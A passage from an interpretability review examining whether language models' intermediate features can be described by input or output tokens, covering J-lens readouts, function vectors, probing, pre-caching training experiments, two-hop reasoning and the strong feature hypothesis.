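The count can also appear when the model has no question to answer. When the researchers asked a model to count the characters in each line silently, the J-lens at the end of a 40-character line showed "lines", "sentence" and "length", then "forty" in later layers. Nearby numbers such as 39, 41 and 43 also appeared, as we would expect if the count is only approximate. Gurnee and colleagues trained classifiers to read the count from early activations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and these were typically off by about five characters.

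The token "forty" appears when the model needs it, but the model can also use the count when no such token is readable. A defender of the endpoint view could describe the count by its token name, but that description can miss the form of the information that controls the line breaks.

### Function vectors and other representations of operations

A model could also carry out an operation without having any feature that represents it. The operation might exist only in the weights, as a rule for turning one vector into another. *Verbalizable Representations* summarizes work by Hernandez and colleagues, who approximated relations between facts in this way. Their map for "plays the instrument" turns a representation of Miles Davis into one of a trumpet. A readout of a single activation wouldn't show this map, because it is a matrix.

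In other cases, the model seems to represent the operation itself. Researchers in 2023 and 2024 called such representations *function vectors* or *task vectors*. When a prompt gives several examples of a task, such as words followed by their opposites, the model can form a vector that stands for the task. If researchers add this vector to the model's activations on a prompt without examples, the model may perform the task on a new word.

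According to *Verbalizable Representations*, researchers have found that vocabulary tokens can describe these vectors, and that a few attention heads carry them between positions. The first finding weakens the claim that operations have no names, since "opposite" is a reasonable label for a vector that makes a model give antonyms. But as with the antonym features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the label doesn't identify which word the model will write.

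If models keep operations separate from the things they operate on, replacing one country with another inside the model should change the capital, language and continent together. Anthropic's researchers tested this by swapping the J-lens vector for France with the one for China across several prompts, and the model gave the corresponding facts about China. They then tried 16 operations on countries, months, animals and number words. The swaps made the expected answer the model's top prediction in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the swaps' strength.

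So a single vector can serve several operations, but the swap often fails. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The researchers suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them in directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for the number tokens. Either explanation would fit the line-wrapping results. The researchers changed only what the operations were applied to, so these trials also don't show how the model represents the operations themselves.

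### Tokens for "what does this mean" in Qwen

Some operations may have a one-token name in one language but not in another. Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens that express whole phrases. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports four tokens that appear in the J-lens of Qwen 3.6 27B on ambiguous text. Three of them, 什么意思 and two similar tokens, mean roughly "what does this mean", and the fourth, 这句话, means "this sentence". The paper calls all four *interpretative meta-tokens* because they seem to describe what the model is doing with the text.

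Besides lines of verse, the meta-tokens appeared on crossword clues, quotations, wordplay and gibberish, and much less often on Wikipedia articles. They were especially common at punctuation, where a model may be summarizing the preceding text. When the team added words that made the context clear, the meta-tokens became less common and the name of the genre appeared earlier.

To test whether these directions matter, the team steered against them on six prompts: two puns, two rhyming poems and two sentences labeled as wordplay. They generated 50 responses per prompt and had a language model judge whether each one recognised the context, counting only responses that were coherent and on topic. For the prompt "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally explained the pun on "beat", but with steering it described the health benefits of eggs. Steering against the meta-tokens reduced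 recognition more than steering against comparison directions.

This is suggestive, but the evidence has several weaknesses:

- **Selection:** The team chose the six prompts because the meta-tokens were prominent in them, and chose the published examples to illustrate the effect.
- **Strength:** They used the strongest steering that left the model coherent, so they may have damaged its ability to recognise jokes in some more general way.
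- **Failed interventions:** Simply removing the directions had little effect, and steering at any single position didn't work.
- **Interpretation:** The tokens might indicate that the model is confused, or be a side effect of working out the context, without representing an operation that does this.

The failure of removal isn't decisive because, as the reviewer points out, J-lens vectors only approximate the directions a model uses, so removing one may leave much of the concept in place. Stronger negative steering can compensate, but it also amplifies whatever else the vector contains. The comparison directions help rule out general damage, but not damage specific to these vectors.

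The reviewer suspects that models that work mainly in English have similar representations that the J-lens can't show because no English token names them. Nobody has yet tested this by looking for the same directions in such a model with a method that covers longer phrases.

### Is a single direction the right unit?

Most methods for finding features look for single directions. A feature that is a single direction can vary only in strength, which suits a concept that is more or less present, such as "spider". A *multi-dimensional feature* can also vary in another way, as the count does along its curve. Gurnee and colleagues cite similar curves for colours, dates and years, and they also cite earlier work on the months of the year.

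Directions and curves can describe the same representation. The ten count features reconstruct the 150 average activations quite accurately, so an analysis based on directions isn't wrong. But it turns one quantity into ten features, and the comparison with line width into many interactions between features. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax". Surveys could also count ten units where there is one underlying variable.

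Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes learned count features with very similar ranges. This suggests that the division of the curve into features isn't arbitrary here, as it might be if larger dictionaries kept dividing it into more pieces. They did find some splitting. Three features covered roughly the same range of 20 to 45 characters, but one was active at all line widths, another was more active on wide lines, and the third was more active close to the limit.

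The curve was easier to interpret than the separate features, but the researchers could find it only because they knew which quantity to measure, so they could sort activations by character count and average them. It is much less clear how to do this for a concept with no obvious scale, such as the tone of an argument. The researchers found the curve by following clues from dictionary features, and they call for methods that could find such structures automatically.

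In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) looked for concepts without assuming that concepts are directions. They collected activations at 100,000 token positions, compressed them to 50 dimensions and treated dense groups of activations as concepts. A language model then judged whether each group was best explained by its tokens, the tokens that followed them, or both.

The results seem to favour the endpoint view. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the labeller judged 93.4% of concepts to be about the input and the other 6.6% to be about both input and output. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were 96.3% and 3.7%. Neither model had a concept about the output alone, though concepts involving both became more common in later layers.

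However, this is weak evidence about intermediate features. The labeller could choose "unclear", but it had no category for a concept that the model infers and uses between input and output. The method also groups whole activations, and J-space content makes up at most a tenth of their variance, so an unspoken word such as "spider" might have little influence on the grouping. At a typical layer, more than half of the tokens belonged to no group. Even if a group contained the whole curve for character count, its label might not identify the quantity that varies along the curve.

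Specht and colleagues show that dropping the assumption that concepts are single directions doesn't by itself produce many concepts that are hard to label with input tokens. A feature's shape doesn't determine whether tokens can describe it. The count, for example, is curved but has a simple description, and a concept along a single direction can lack a one-token name.

### What probing can prove about use

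A *probe* is a simple model that researchers train to predict some property from a language model's activations. If the probe predicts the property accurately on new data, the activations contain information about it. The language model may still not use this information, or may represent the property in a different form from the one the probe was built to detect.

In the line-break study, the character count lies on a curve, though a linear probe predicted it with an R² of 0.985. A linear probe can succeed on a curve if some direction through the space increases steadily along it. For example, the height of a point on a helix tells you how far along the helix it is, even though the helix also winds around. The probe finds the height but misses the rotation that makes the count easy to compare with the line width.

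A probe can also find information that has no effect at the position being probed. Ma and Rui's probes could predict rhymes from the line break in models where patching that position changed almost nothing. Showing that a probe beats random guessing doesn't rule this out, because the information is there.

A failure to find something is also hard to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues began with probes and patching and made little progress. They hadn't separated line width from character count, they didn't expect the width to be represented only at line breaks, and they looked for single directions. Dictionary features helped them work out what to look for, and probes then became useful for measuring the curve and studying the attention heads.

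To show that the model uses the information a probe finds, researchers need to change that information and predict the result. They can do this by replacing the representation of a 42-character count with that of another count. Deleting the whole subspace is less conclusive because other features might share its dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues argue that such sharing is less likely here because the count is active on most tokens, and the damage from the deletion was indeed largely confined to line breaks.

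A model may use a property even when an intervention on it fails. Sonnet 4.5 must have used information about the language to continue the passage in Spanish, even though swapping "Spanish" for "French" had no effect.

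## Theory and training experiments: why next-token training produces such features

The vector at a given position in a language model can contain information that doesn't seem to help predict the next token, such as a character count near the start of a line or a rhyming word several tokens before it is due. This may be surprising, because training scores the model's prediction at each position only against the next token.

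Bridge entities are easier to explain than features that don't help predict the next token. On the question about the animal that spins webs, the next token is "8", and identifying the spider helps the model predict it. Training on that token can therefore reward a feature for "spider", although the model might memorise the answer instead. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) call a feature useless at a given position if an optimal predictor of the next token wouldn't need it.

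### How later tokens shape earlier activations

Training minimises the sum of the losses at all positions, and later positions can attend to earlier ones. The vector hᵢ at position i therefore affects its own loss Lᵢ and every later loss Lⱼ. Its gradient, which tells training how to change it, is

∂L/∂hᵢ = ∂Lᵢ/∂hᵢ + Σ_{j>i} ∂Lⱼ/∂hᵢ

The first term trains the model to compute information that helps predict the next token, and the sum trains it to compute information that helps predict later tokens. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", attention can carry information about basketball from "Jordan" to "of", so the gradient of the loss at "of" flows back to "Jordan".

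This shows that training can produce features for later use, but not how often it does. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) compares two explanations for why activations contain information about later tokens. In *pre-caching*, the model computes features for use in later predictions, even though they don't help with the current one. In *breadcrumbs*, the features that help with the current prediction also happen to help with later ones, so the model doesn't have to give anything up to prepare for them.

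They separated the two with *myopic training*, which deletes the sum from the gradient. A myopic model can still attend to earlier positions, but losses at later positions no longer influence what the earlier ones compute. If pre-caching matters, the myopic model should predict worse than one trained normally.

They first built a task that requires pre-caching. The model reads random numbers x₁, x₂ and so on. At each position it usually has to output the current number, but with probability p it has to output

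sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

A two-layer transformer can sum the sines of ten numbers by computing each sine as its number arrives and adding up the stored values at the end. A myopic model isn't trained to store the sines for later use, so it has to compute all ten at once.

With p = 0.01, the ordinary model's loss was 0.096 and the myopic model's was 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero. Probes found each sine in the ordinary model at the position of its input number. There is a 90% chance that a given sine is never needed (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), but the ordinary model computes them all.

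Wu and colleagues got quite different results on real text, using models with the GPT-2 Small architecture trained from scratch. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a model that couldn't use earlier tokens. The myopic model therefore got about 94% of the benefit of context without any pre-caching, which mostly supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis for models of this size.

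Pre-caching became more important in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. This trend is weaker evidence than the GPT-2 result because the researchers started from models that had already been trained normally, so the myopic versions began with whatever pre-cached features the originals had learned. The training texts were also only 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for long-range preparation.

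### Features that appear because positions share weights

A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature can also appear at positions where it is useless. For example, a model that needs a character count near the end of a line may learn weights that also compute the count near the start. Rofin and colleagues call this *circuit sharing*.

The training gradient for a feature at a particular layer and position can be split into three parts. The direct part passes through that position's vector to the next-token loss, the pre-cached part passes through the same vector to later losses, and the shared part doesn't pass through that vector. The three parts add up exactly to the whole gradient.

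To find out which part produced a feature, the researchers trained a model and fitted probes to locate the feature. They then repeated the training with the same starting weights and data order, measuring how much each part moved the feature towards its final value.

They tested their account on a task in which the first ten tokens are random and the model then has to output the token that most often followed "A" among them. A good solution marks each token that comes after an "A", although this doesn't help predict the random tokens. Ordinary models got the first answer right at least 99% of the time on average, compared with 76% for myopic models.

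In a more realistic case, Rofin and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from a list of previous moves. Each token names the square where a player put a disc, but the disc may later change colour, so no token gives the current state of the board. The researchers counted a square as useful for the next prediction if changing the colour of its disc would change the set of legal moves.

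Probes read the useful squares better than the useless ones at every layer. Direct learning had no clear effect on the useless squares, but pre-caching and circuit sharing helped the model represent them. Circuit sharing had the larger estimated effect, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 9.9 on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.6 to 3.1 for pre-caching. The intervals overlap slightly, and the figures come from a single training run.

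A feature's presence at a position is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it there or later. Circuit sharing may partly explain why probes can find information about a rhyme at a line break where patching has no effect.

### What does ordinary text require?

Rofin and colleagues also trained four-layer models on simple children's stories. The average loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. This gap is more than six times GPT-2's, although these models are much smaller, so size can't be the only factor in how much pre-caching matters. The stories are simpler than GPT-2's training text, and 1,000 training steps may not have been enough for the myopic models to close the gap.

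Most of the features examined didn't depend on pre-caching. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about equally well in both kinds of model. The exception was how far through the story a token came. The models received only short excerpts, so they had to infer this from the content. In the middle layers, pre-caching contributed more to this feature than direct learning did. No single token stands for this quantity, so it is a small example of how training for later tokens can produce features that lists of tokens describe badly.

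Retraining a large model for this analysis would be too expensive. For Gemma 2 2B, Rofin and colleagues instead removed dictionary features one at a time and calculated

Q = (total change in later predictions) / (change in the next prediction)

Features with very high or very low Q were more likely than others to concern code or the structure of text. The highest value, about 13,700, belonged to a feature for class and method definitions in programs. A ratio this large means removing the feature hardly changed the next prediction, so describing the feature only by its effect on the next token would miss almost all of what it does. But Q measures what a feature does in the finished model, which may not be why training produced it.

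Rofin and colleagues then tested whether features with a high Q help to predict particular later tokens. For each distance up to five tokens ahead, they trained a linear map to predict the token at that distance from the current vector. These maps relied less on features with a high Q than on others. The researchers call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

It is good evidence about what a linear predictor uses on typical text, but weaker evidence against planning. A feature could affect later predictions only in combination with others, and a linear map would not detect that. A trend across thousands of features could also hold even if a few features represent planned words. In addition, the rhyme experiments that changed later words mostly used larger models.

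The amount of preparation also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's hidden states carry about the tokens it later generates. On text from an artificial grammar, the hidden states carried information mainly about the next few tokens. On path-finding problems, they also carried a comparatively large amount of information about more distant tokens. This held for models trained to predict only the next token and for models trained to predict several tokens at once.

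### Abstract features from filling in blanks

Predictive tasks other than next-token prediction can also produce abstract features. Ferry, Ching and Kawai (2023), in *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers*, trained small transformers to fill in hidden squares on a board. Each board had one or more objects, which were fixed arrangements of tokens, on a uniform background. The same token could occur in several objects, so a single visible token often didn't identify the object.

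In the middle of the network, the vectors for tokens with related meanings, such as parts of the same object, temporarily moved close together. Ferry and colleagues manipulated these representations and concluded that they are central to the network's decisions.

The vocabulary had no token for an object, and the network received no explicit information about objects. Representing them still helped directly with the task, because recognising an object helps to fill in its missing parts. The experiment shows that training on a prediction task can produce useful concepts that the vocabulary has no tokens for. It doesn't test whether a model stores information for later positions, because the network received the whole board at once.

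### Combining two invented facts

To rule out memorised answers to two-step questions, Balesni, Korbak and Evans trained models on invented facts (*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, 2024, earlier titled *The Two-Hop Curse*). For example, a model learned separately that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The researchers then asked where Russ's spouse was born and required an immediate answer.

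Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o did no better than chance when answering the two-step questions directly. They had learned the individual facts, and could usually answer if they wrote out the middle step. The training data even included 450 other sets of facts with direct answers to their two-step questions, to encourage the models to learn the method.

The models may have failed because they stored the second fact in too early a layer, as *Hopping Too Late* proposed for similar failures. But if which fact came in the earlier layer were random and nothing else were wrong, the models should have succeeded about half the time. Balesni and colleagues also trained Llama to store the first facts in earlier layers than the second facts, but this didn't help.

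Llama did better than chance when the two facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. It also answered about 20% of questions correctly when only the first fact was invented. For example, after learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, it had to name Scala's creator using a fact it had learned earlier. The model couldn't have memorised the answer because the person was fictional, so this is strong evidence that it can combine separately learned facts without writing the middle step.

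*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) had already found two-step reasoning in small models trained on artificial data. According to Balesni and colleagues, these models *grokked* the task after many passes over the data, meaning that they began to generalise long after memorising the training examples. The ratio of two-step examples to single facts was crucial, and the learned circuits failed on questions outside the training distribution. Each example was only three tokens long, so the language problem was much easier than Llama's.

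### When the output form of a concept isn't usable as input

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the middle entity has to serve as both an output and an input. Training on whom Russ married rewards a representation that makes the model output "Hay", while training on where Hay was born uses "Hay" as an input. The representation that makes the model output a name may not be one that later layers can use to look up another fact. Writing out the name solves this problem because the name then becomes an input token.

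Two later papers support parts of this explanation. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) added training examples that map each middle token to itself, such as "Hay" to "Hay". This let models combine facts in artificial tasks where they had failed. Without these examples, a model can learn the two facts using unrelated features for the entity they share.

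*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models succeed at two-step reasoning when the second step follows the training distribution and fail when it doesn't. When they fail, the lower layers represent the middle entity correctly, but the upper layers have learned mainly to turn it into an output rather than use it in further reasoning. Recurrent-style training, which lets the model reuse its reasoning circuitry, substantially improved the results.

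Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested the explanation in pretrained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Shi taught them altered facts, such as a new country of citizenship for a real person, then asked who the head of state of that person's country was. The models could repeat the new facts almost perfectly, but answered only about 30% of the two-step questions correctly. They often named the new country instead.

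Shi then added a term to the training loss:

‖h(description) − h(entity)‖² / ‖h(entity)‖²

Here h(description) is the vector at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of [person]", and h(entity) is the original model's vector after reading "This is about Japan". The extra term makes the model represent the description as if it had just read the country's name.

With this term, accuracy rose to between 62% and 71%, compared with 51% to 54% for the original models on the same questions with their original facts. On the questions from Balesni and colleagues that involve one invented fact, Llama's accuracy rose from 17% to 49%. Its accuracy was 67% when Shi named the real entity directly.

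The improvement shows that the models in these cases could do the second step if they had a suitable representation of the middle entity. But the result comes from one preprint, and the middle entity was always something the model had already learned. When both facts are invented, the model may have no well-developed representation of that entity to use as a target, so the result only partly explains the failure on questions like the one about Russ.

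### What keeps intermediate features close to words?

None of this explains why vocabulary-based lenses find intermediate concepts at all, since a model could represent "spider" in its middle layers along a direction unrelated to the one that makes it write "spider".

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* proposes that many parts of a model may need to write or read the same concept, so it is efficient for them to share one direction for it, much as separate parts of a computer program share an interface. The choice of direction doesn't matter, as long as all the parts use the same one across many prompts and training updates.

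The output matrix can determine which direction represents a concept because models often use a concept to output its name. On a single prompt, training might strengthen a fairly arbitrary direction. Over many prompts, the arbitrary parts tend to cancel out, while the movement towards the word's output direction accumulates. For example, suppose that each of 10,000 updates moves a representation by one unit in a random direction and by 0.1 units towards the output direction for "basketball". The random movements add up to about 100 units (√10,000), while the consistent ones add up to 1,000.

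This explanation implies that a concept needn't be close to any word if it has no token, or if only one circuit writes it and one other circuit reads it. It would also fit the finding that the J-lens misses the curve on which a model counts characters. But the reviewer offers it as a hypothesis, and nobody has tested it by following these directions during training.

Shi's experiments suggest that the shared direction can be quite different from the output direction. Shi kept everything else in the method the same and changed only the target for the middle entity's vector:

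| Target | Two-step accuracy across the three models |
|---|---|
| Vector after reading the entity's name | 62–71% |
| Vector just before the model repeats the name | 49–67% |
| Output direction for the name | 22–23% |
| Input embedding of the name | 25–27% |
| Vector after reading an unrelated name | 15–23% |

Making the vector resemble the output direction worked worse than leaving out the extra term. Using the vector from just before the model repeats a name worked much better, even though that vector also leads the model to say the name. Shi found that this vector also contains the representation the model forms when it reads the name.

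The output direction may still be useful as part of a representation, despite the result of this comparison. The extra term pulls the whole vector towards its target, so using the output direction alone as the target may remove other information that later layers need.

Shi also applied the logit lens to 1,302 facts that Qwen2.5-7B could recall. At the point where the model states the entity, the right one was among the top ten tokens for 78% of the facts. When the same entity was the middle step of a question, it was in the top ten for at most 0.1% of them in layers 8 to 26. Shi looked at only one position in the question and didn't use the J-lens, which is better at finding intermediate words in some models. Still, this is evidence that a readout based directly on the output matrix can almost always miss a middle step, even one with an ordinary name.

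### Models trained to reason in vectors

Most current reasoning models write intermediate steps as text and read them back. A *latent-reasoning model* instead passes vectors from one step to the next. It doesn't have to turn each intermediate result into a word, so training puts less pressure on the result to stay close to a word's direction.

The reviewer suggests that with enough of this training, a model's representations may drift far from directions that correspond to human language. Vocabulary lenses could then stop working well. This conjecture follows naturally from the explanation based on shared directions, but the review presents no measurements from such models.

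The drift might also be limited, because a latent-reasoning model still has to read a question and write an answer in words, and it may start out as an ordinary language model with established directions for many concepts. Researchers could measure the drift by training two copies of a model on the same problems, one reasoning in text and the other in vectors, and comparing how often a lens finds known intermediate results in each. When the lens misses a result, they could use swaps to check whether it is still there.

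### Do results from small models carry over?

Training small models from scratch lets researchers control what the models learn, but it changes the learning problem. A real entity such as Japan appears many times in pretraining text, sometimes as the answer and sometimes as the subject of a further fact, which could encourage a model to use one representation for both roles. A model has much less reason to do this for an invented person who appears in only two facts. If it fails to combine those facts, the result may overstate how hard it is for models to combine facts learned in pretraining.

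Larger models don't automatically avoid the problem either. After ordinary fine-tuning on altered facts, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 answered 30% of Shi's two-step questions correctly, and the 14-billion-parameter version only 38%. Both are small compared with the models in which Anthropic's researchers successfully swapped bridge entities.

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, trained a three-layer transformer to combine two facts in a prompt that also contained distracting ones. The model guessed at random for a long time, then abruptly reached 100% accuracy. Their experiments on large language models suggest that the same mechanisms operate there. But both facts were in the prompt, so this doesn't show how large models combine facts stored in their weights.

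No one has run a comparable test of pre-caching in a large model. Wu and colleagues trained their GPT-2 models from scratch both ways, and doing the same at a much larger size would show whether the trend they found continues without starting from ordinarily trained models.

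## Can every intermediate feature be redescribed by its inputs or outputs?

When researchers report a feature that doesn't seem to match input or output tokens, they usually describe it by what activates it or how it affects the output. For example, the character count depends on the text since the last line break, and the feature for "-ight" words makes such words more likely. A defender of the endpoint view could conclude that every feature has an input or output description if we look hard enough.

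### The complete description of a unit

One version of this argument is true whatever the experiments find. A language model computes everything from its input, so a unit's activation is some function a(x) of the text x. The unit can affect the model's behaviour only by changing the probabilities of tokens. If we knew a(x) for every text, and how every possible activation would change every token's probability, we would know everything about the unit's behaviour. We would need both, because two neurons with the same reading vector but different writing vectors activate on the same texts but have different effects.

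The "spider" feature fits easily into this scheme. It activates on phrases like "the animal that spins webs" as well as on the word itself, and its effect on "8" in the question about legs is one of many effects it has.

But the same argument applies to any component of any computer program, so we learn nothing specific about language models from it. The list is also far too long to write down, since GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of just ten tokens. The endpoint view is useful only if a short description can replace the list. To test a description, we could give it to someone with a new prompt but no access to the model, and ask them to predict when the unit will be active and what will happen if we change it.

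Surveys test the second prediction mainly by amplifying a unit on neutral openings such as "I think that". These openings contain no question for the unit to help answer, so the tests don't show whether a description predicts the unit's effect on a computation.

### Predicting what happens when China replaces France

A direction that stands for France could have the input description "active when the text mentions or implies France" and the output description "makes 'France', 'French' and related words more likely". I made these up, but they are about as good as short descriptions get. Researchers could replace France with China inside the model on prompts about France's capital, language and continent.

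The input description doesn't predict the result, because it covers only when the direction is active. A reader could add the assumption that the model will behave as if the text had mentioned China. This gives the right answers, but they come mostly from the added assumption. The word "France" is still in the prompt, so the assumption requires later layers to get the country from this direction and ignore every other trace of that word.

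Read literally, the output description for China predicts the answer "China" to all three questions. If its related words included "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia", a reader could choose the one that fits each question, but only by using their own knowledge of geography to match the country to the question, a step the description leaves out.

A more useful description is "the country under discussion, which later layers use to look up facts". Anyone who knows some geography could use it to predict all three answers. The description is short and partly about the input, so a broad version of the endpoint view could include it. But a list of activating texts or promoted tokens alone wouldn't show researchers that later layers use the feature to look up facts.

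### What happened in 192 swaps

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that after this swap, the model answered all three questions as if they were about China. "France" appears in these prompts, so it isn't an unspoken middle step like "Texas" in the question about Dallas. The experiment tests whether different later computations use the same representation of a country.

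Results across all 192 swaps differed greatly by category. Each category had 48 swaps, because its four items can replace one another in 12 ways and there were four types of question.

| Category | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| Countries | 42 of 48 |
| Months and animals | 34 of 96, with months doing better |
| Number words | 0 of 48 |
| All categories | 76 of 192 |

The country results suggest that many later computations read the same variable. If the model used one direction for France to find the country's capital and an unrelated direction to find its language, a single swap would tend to change only one of the answers.

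The main alternative is the addition account of France and Paris, in which the model doesn't look anything up. If that account is right, "adds something Chinese to the answer" would be an adequate output description. The account is most plausible for countries, where the swaps also worked best. It fits continents less well, because France and Germany share a continent but not a capital or a language.

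When a swap failed, the model usually still gave the correct answer for the original item, often with the new answer further down its ranking. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised the number of successes from 76 to 101. Countries can account for at most six of the extra 25, so at least 19 came from other categories.

A double-strength swap changes the amount of each concept by twice as much as an exchange would. Suppose an activation contains 2 units of the source concept and 0.5 of the target. A normal swap changes these amounts to 0.5 and 2, while a double-strength swap changes them to −1 and 3.5. The extra successes show that the directions can influence the answer, but they are weaker evidence about how the model normally uses those directions.

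### Why did number words fail?

Swaps failed mostly when the original concept was weakly present along its J-lens vector. The researchers measured this with the cosine similarity between the activation and the vector, which was highest for countries and lowest for number words. The relationship partly follows from the method, because a swap changes little when the activation contains hardly any of either concept.

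The score of 0 out of 48 therefore doesn't show that the model lacks a shared representation of seven, since it may have one that the J-lens vector doesn't match. In the earlier arithmetic experiments, swapping J-lens vectors worked for a calculated value such as 42, but had essentially no effect for numbers in the prompt, such as 4 and 17. The number words in this experiment were also in the prompt, so the J-lens may be better at capturing numbers the model has calculated than numbers it has read.

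One could test this by building number directions from average activations, as the researchers did for the value 21, and repeating the swaps with the same questions. If a single direction for "seven" then worked across all four, the J-lens would have caused the failures.

Either way, the failures show that a token's name isn't enough to predict what its J-lens vector does. Someone who relied only on the names "France" and "seven" would expect both swaps to work, and would be wrong about every number word. A defender could fairly reply that a proper input description would include how weakly the "seven" direction responds to the word "seven", which would give us reason not to expect much from the swap.

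### Do later layers respond more strongly to these directions?

If many later computations use J-lens directions, there should be signs of this in the model's weights. For a direction v of length one, the researchers calculated how strongly the next MLP layer responds to it:

gain(v) = (length of the MLP's output for v) / (median length for random directions)

The gain of J-lens vectors was about 1 in the first third of the model, rose to about 10 in the middle layers, and fell again near the end. The gain of ordinary neurons' writing vectors stayed near 1 throughout.

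The tenfold figure is only a rough guide to what happens when the model processes text. An MLP layer normally receives a direction mixed with everything else in the residual stream, and the researchers acknowledge that the gain may depend on this context. A strong response may also involve only a few neurons.

The researchers also estimated the number of neurons more directly. They divided dictionary features into six equal groups by how closely they aligned with the J-space, then found the feature that best matched each neuron's reading weights. By chance, each group would contain the best match for about 17% of neurons. The most aligned group contained it for up to 42%, and the least aligned group for 6%. Many neurons therefore seem well placed to read J-space content, though matching weights don't prove that they use it.

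Behavioural experiments provide some evidence too. The researchers inserted a concept into the model's activations and asked whether it detected an implanted thought. The model normally reported the concept in 54% of trials, but this fell to 9% when the researchers disabled the 1% of middle-layer attention heads that best relay J-lens directions between positions. Disabling random heads in the same layers didn't reduce the rate. In ordinary text, disabling the relay heads changed the model's top next-token prediction at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. A description based on the next token would therefore miss much of what the relay heads contribute.

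### When removing "France" makes the model say "France"

An output description can also be wrong about whether a direction makes a word more or less likely. In another experiment, the researchers gave the model sentences that implied a concept, such as "Their trip included croissants, the Louvre, and a climb up the famous iron tower", and asked it to name either the country described or a different one. They then removed the J-lens vector for the implied concept from either the early or the late layers in the J-space's range.

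Removing the vector from the late layers made the model less likely to say the concept's name in both tasks, as the output description predicts. Removing it from the early layers hardly affected the naming task, but made the model give the forbidden answer about five times as often in the avoidance task. The model seems to need the early representation of France to identify which answer to avoid.

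The researchers used only 63 examples on which the model originally did well at both tasks, so almost any disturbance could have made it do worse. To test this, they applied an equally large change using another concept from the same category. This increased the failure rate significantly less, so disturbance alone probably doesn't explain the result.

The description "makes 'France' more likely" is therefore true on average but wrong for the early layers in the avoidance task. We could add "except when the model has been told to avoid it", but we would only know to add this after running the experiment. Each layer has its own J-lens vector for "France", so someone defending output descriptions could describe the early and late vectors separately. This would help, but the early vector's description would still have to cover both naming "France" and avoiding it.

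### The strong feature hypothesis

A different objection is that labels may describe concepts that people have but the model doesn't. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) raises several doubts of this kind. Smith wrote the essay while working on language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, but it gives a personal view.

Smith distinguishes two versions of the *linear representation hypothesis*. The weak version holds that neural networks use directions to represent some or many of the variables in their computations, and Smith thinks the evidence for this is good. The strong version holds that they represent all or nearly all of these variables this way. Researchers often add an assumption that each direction has one meaning, which people can understand without looking at the rest of the network. If this assumption and the strong version are both true, a large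 enough catalogue of labeled features would completely describe the model. Smith considers this combination, the *strong feature hypothesis*, unlikely.

As an objection, Smith gives the example of a program that repeats a step and keeps a counter of the repetitions. The counter has a simple role, but it may correspond to nothing in the program's input or output, so we can understand it only by understanding the program. Smith contrasts it with a feature for the nth item in a list, which tracks something in the text. The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku also tracks something in the text, so it is an input feature too. The intermediate values 21 and 42 are closer to Smith's counter, but they are still simple functions of the numbers in the prompt. Smith gives no example of such a counter in a real language model, and argues only that it would be surprising if every internal variable had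 a meaning in terms of inputs or outputs.

Smith also argues that a feature's meaning depends on how the network uses it, which may vary with context. When Smith studied how small Pythia models handle relative clauses, some features seemed to represent whether a noun was singular or plural. But the texts that most activated these features suggested narrower meanings. A label based on those texts could be accurate and still miss the feature's role in the sentences Smith studied.

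The most far-reaching objection is that a system can have knowledge without representing it in any specific place. Smith takes this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who calls it *tacit* representation. A chess player's knowledge of how knights move might be an explicit rule that the player looks up, or it might be spread across many habits and heuristics. The chess program AlphaZero might choose one move over another because of a search 200 moves deep, without any internal state that represents the reason. If language models have much tacit knowledge, even accurate labels for every feature would leave some of it out.

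### How strong are these objections?

The objections make a stronger case that the strong hypothesis is unproven than that it is false. A reader pointed out in the essay's comments that current techniques can't distinguish a model whose variables aren't directions from one whose directions stand for things people can't understand. Smith agreed that these are separate hypotheses and that the linear one is hard to test in isolation.

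Another reader suggested a reason to expect directions. When a model has to decide between two options, it can measure how far an activation lies along the direction perpendicular to the boundary between them. This is plausible for simple decisions, but less so for quantities such as the character count, which lies on a curve. Smith replied that the type of representation is an empirical question.

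Smith also thought that the strong hypothesis predicts a fixed set of true features, which a large enough sparse autoencoder should find. Smith knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models. Dictionaries of different sizes have now been found to learn similar features for character counts, which is a small piece of evidence for the prediction. But this is only one quantity in one model, so it doesn't tell us much about features in general.

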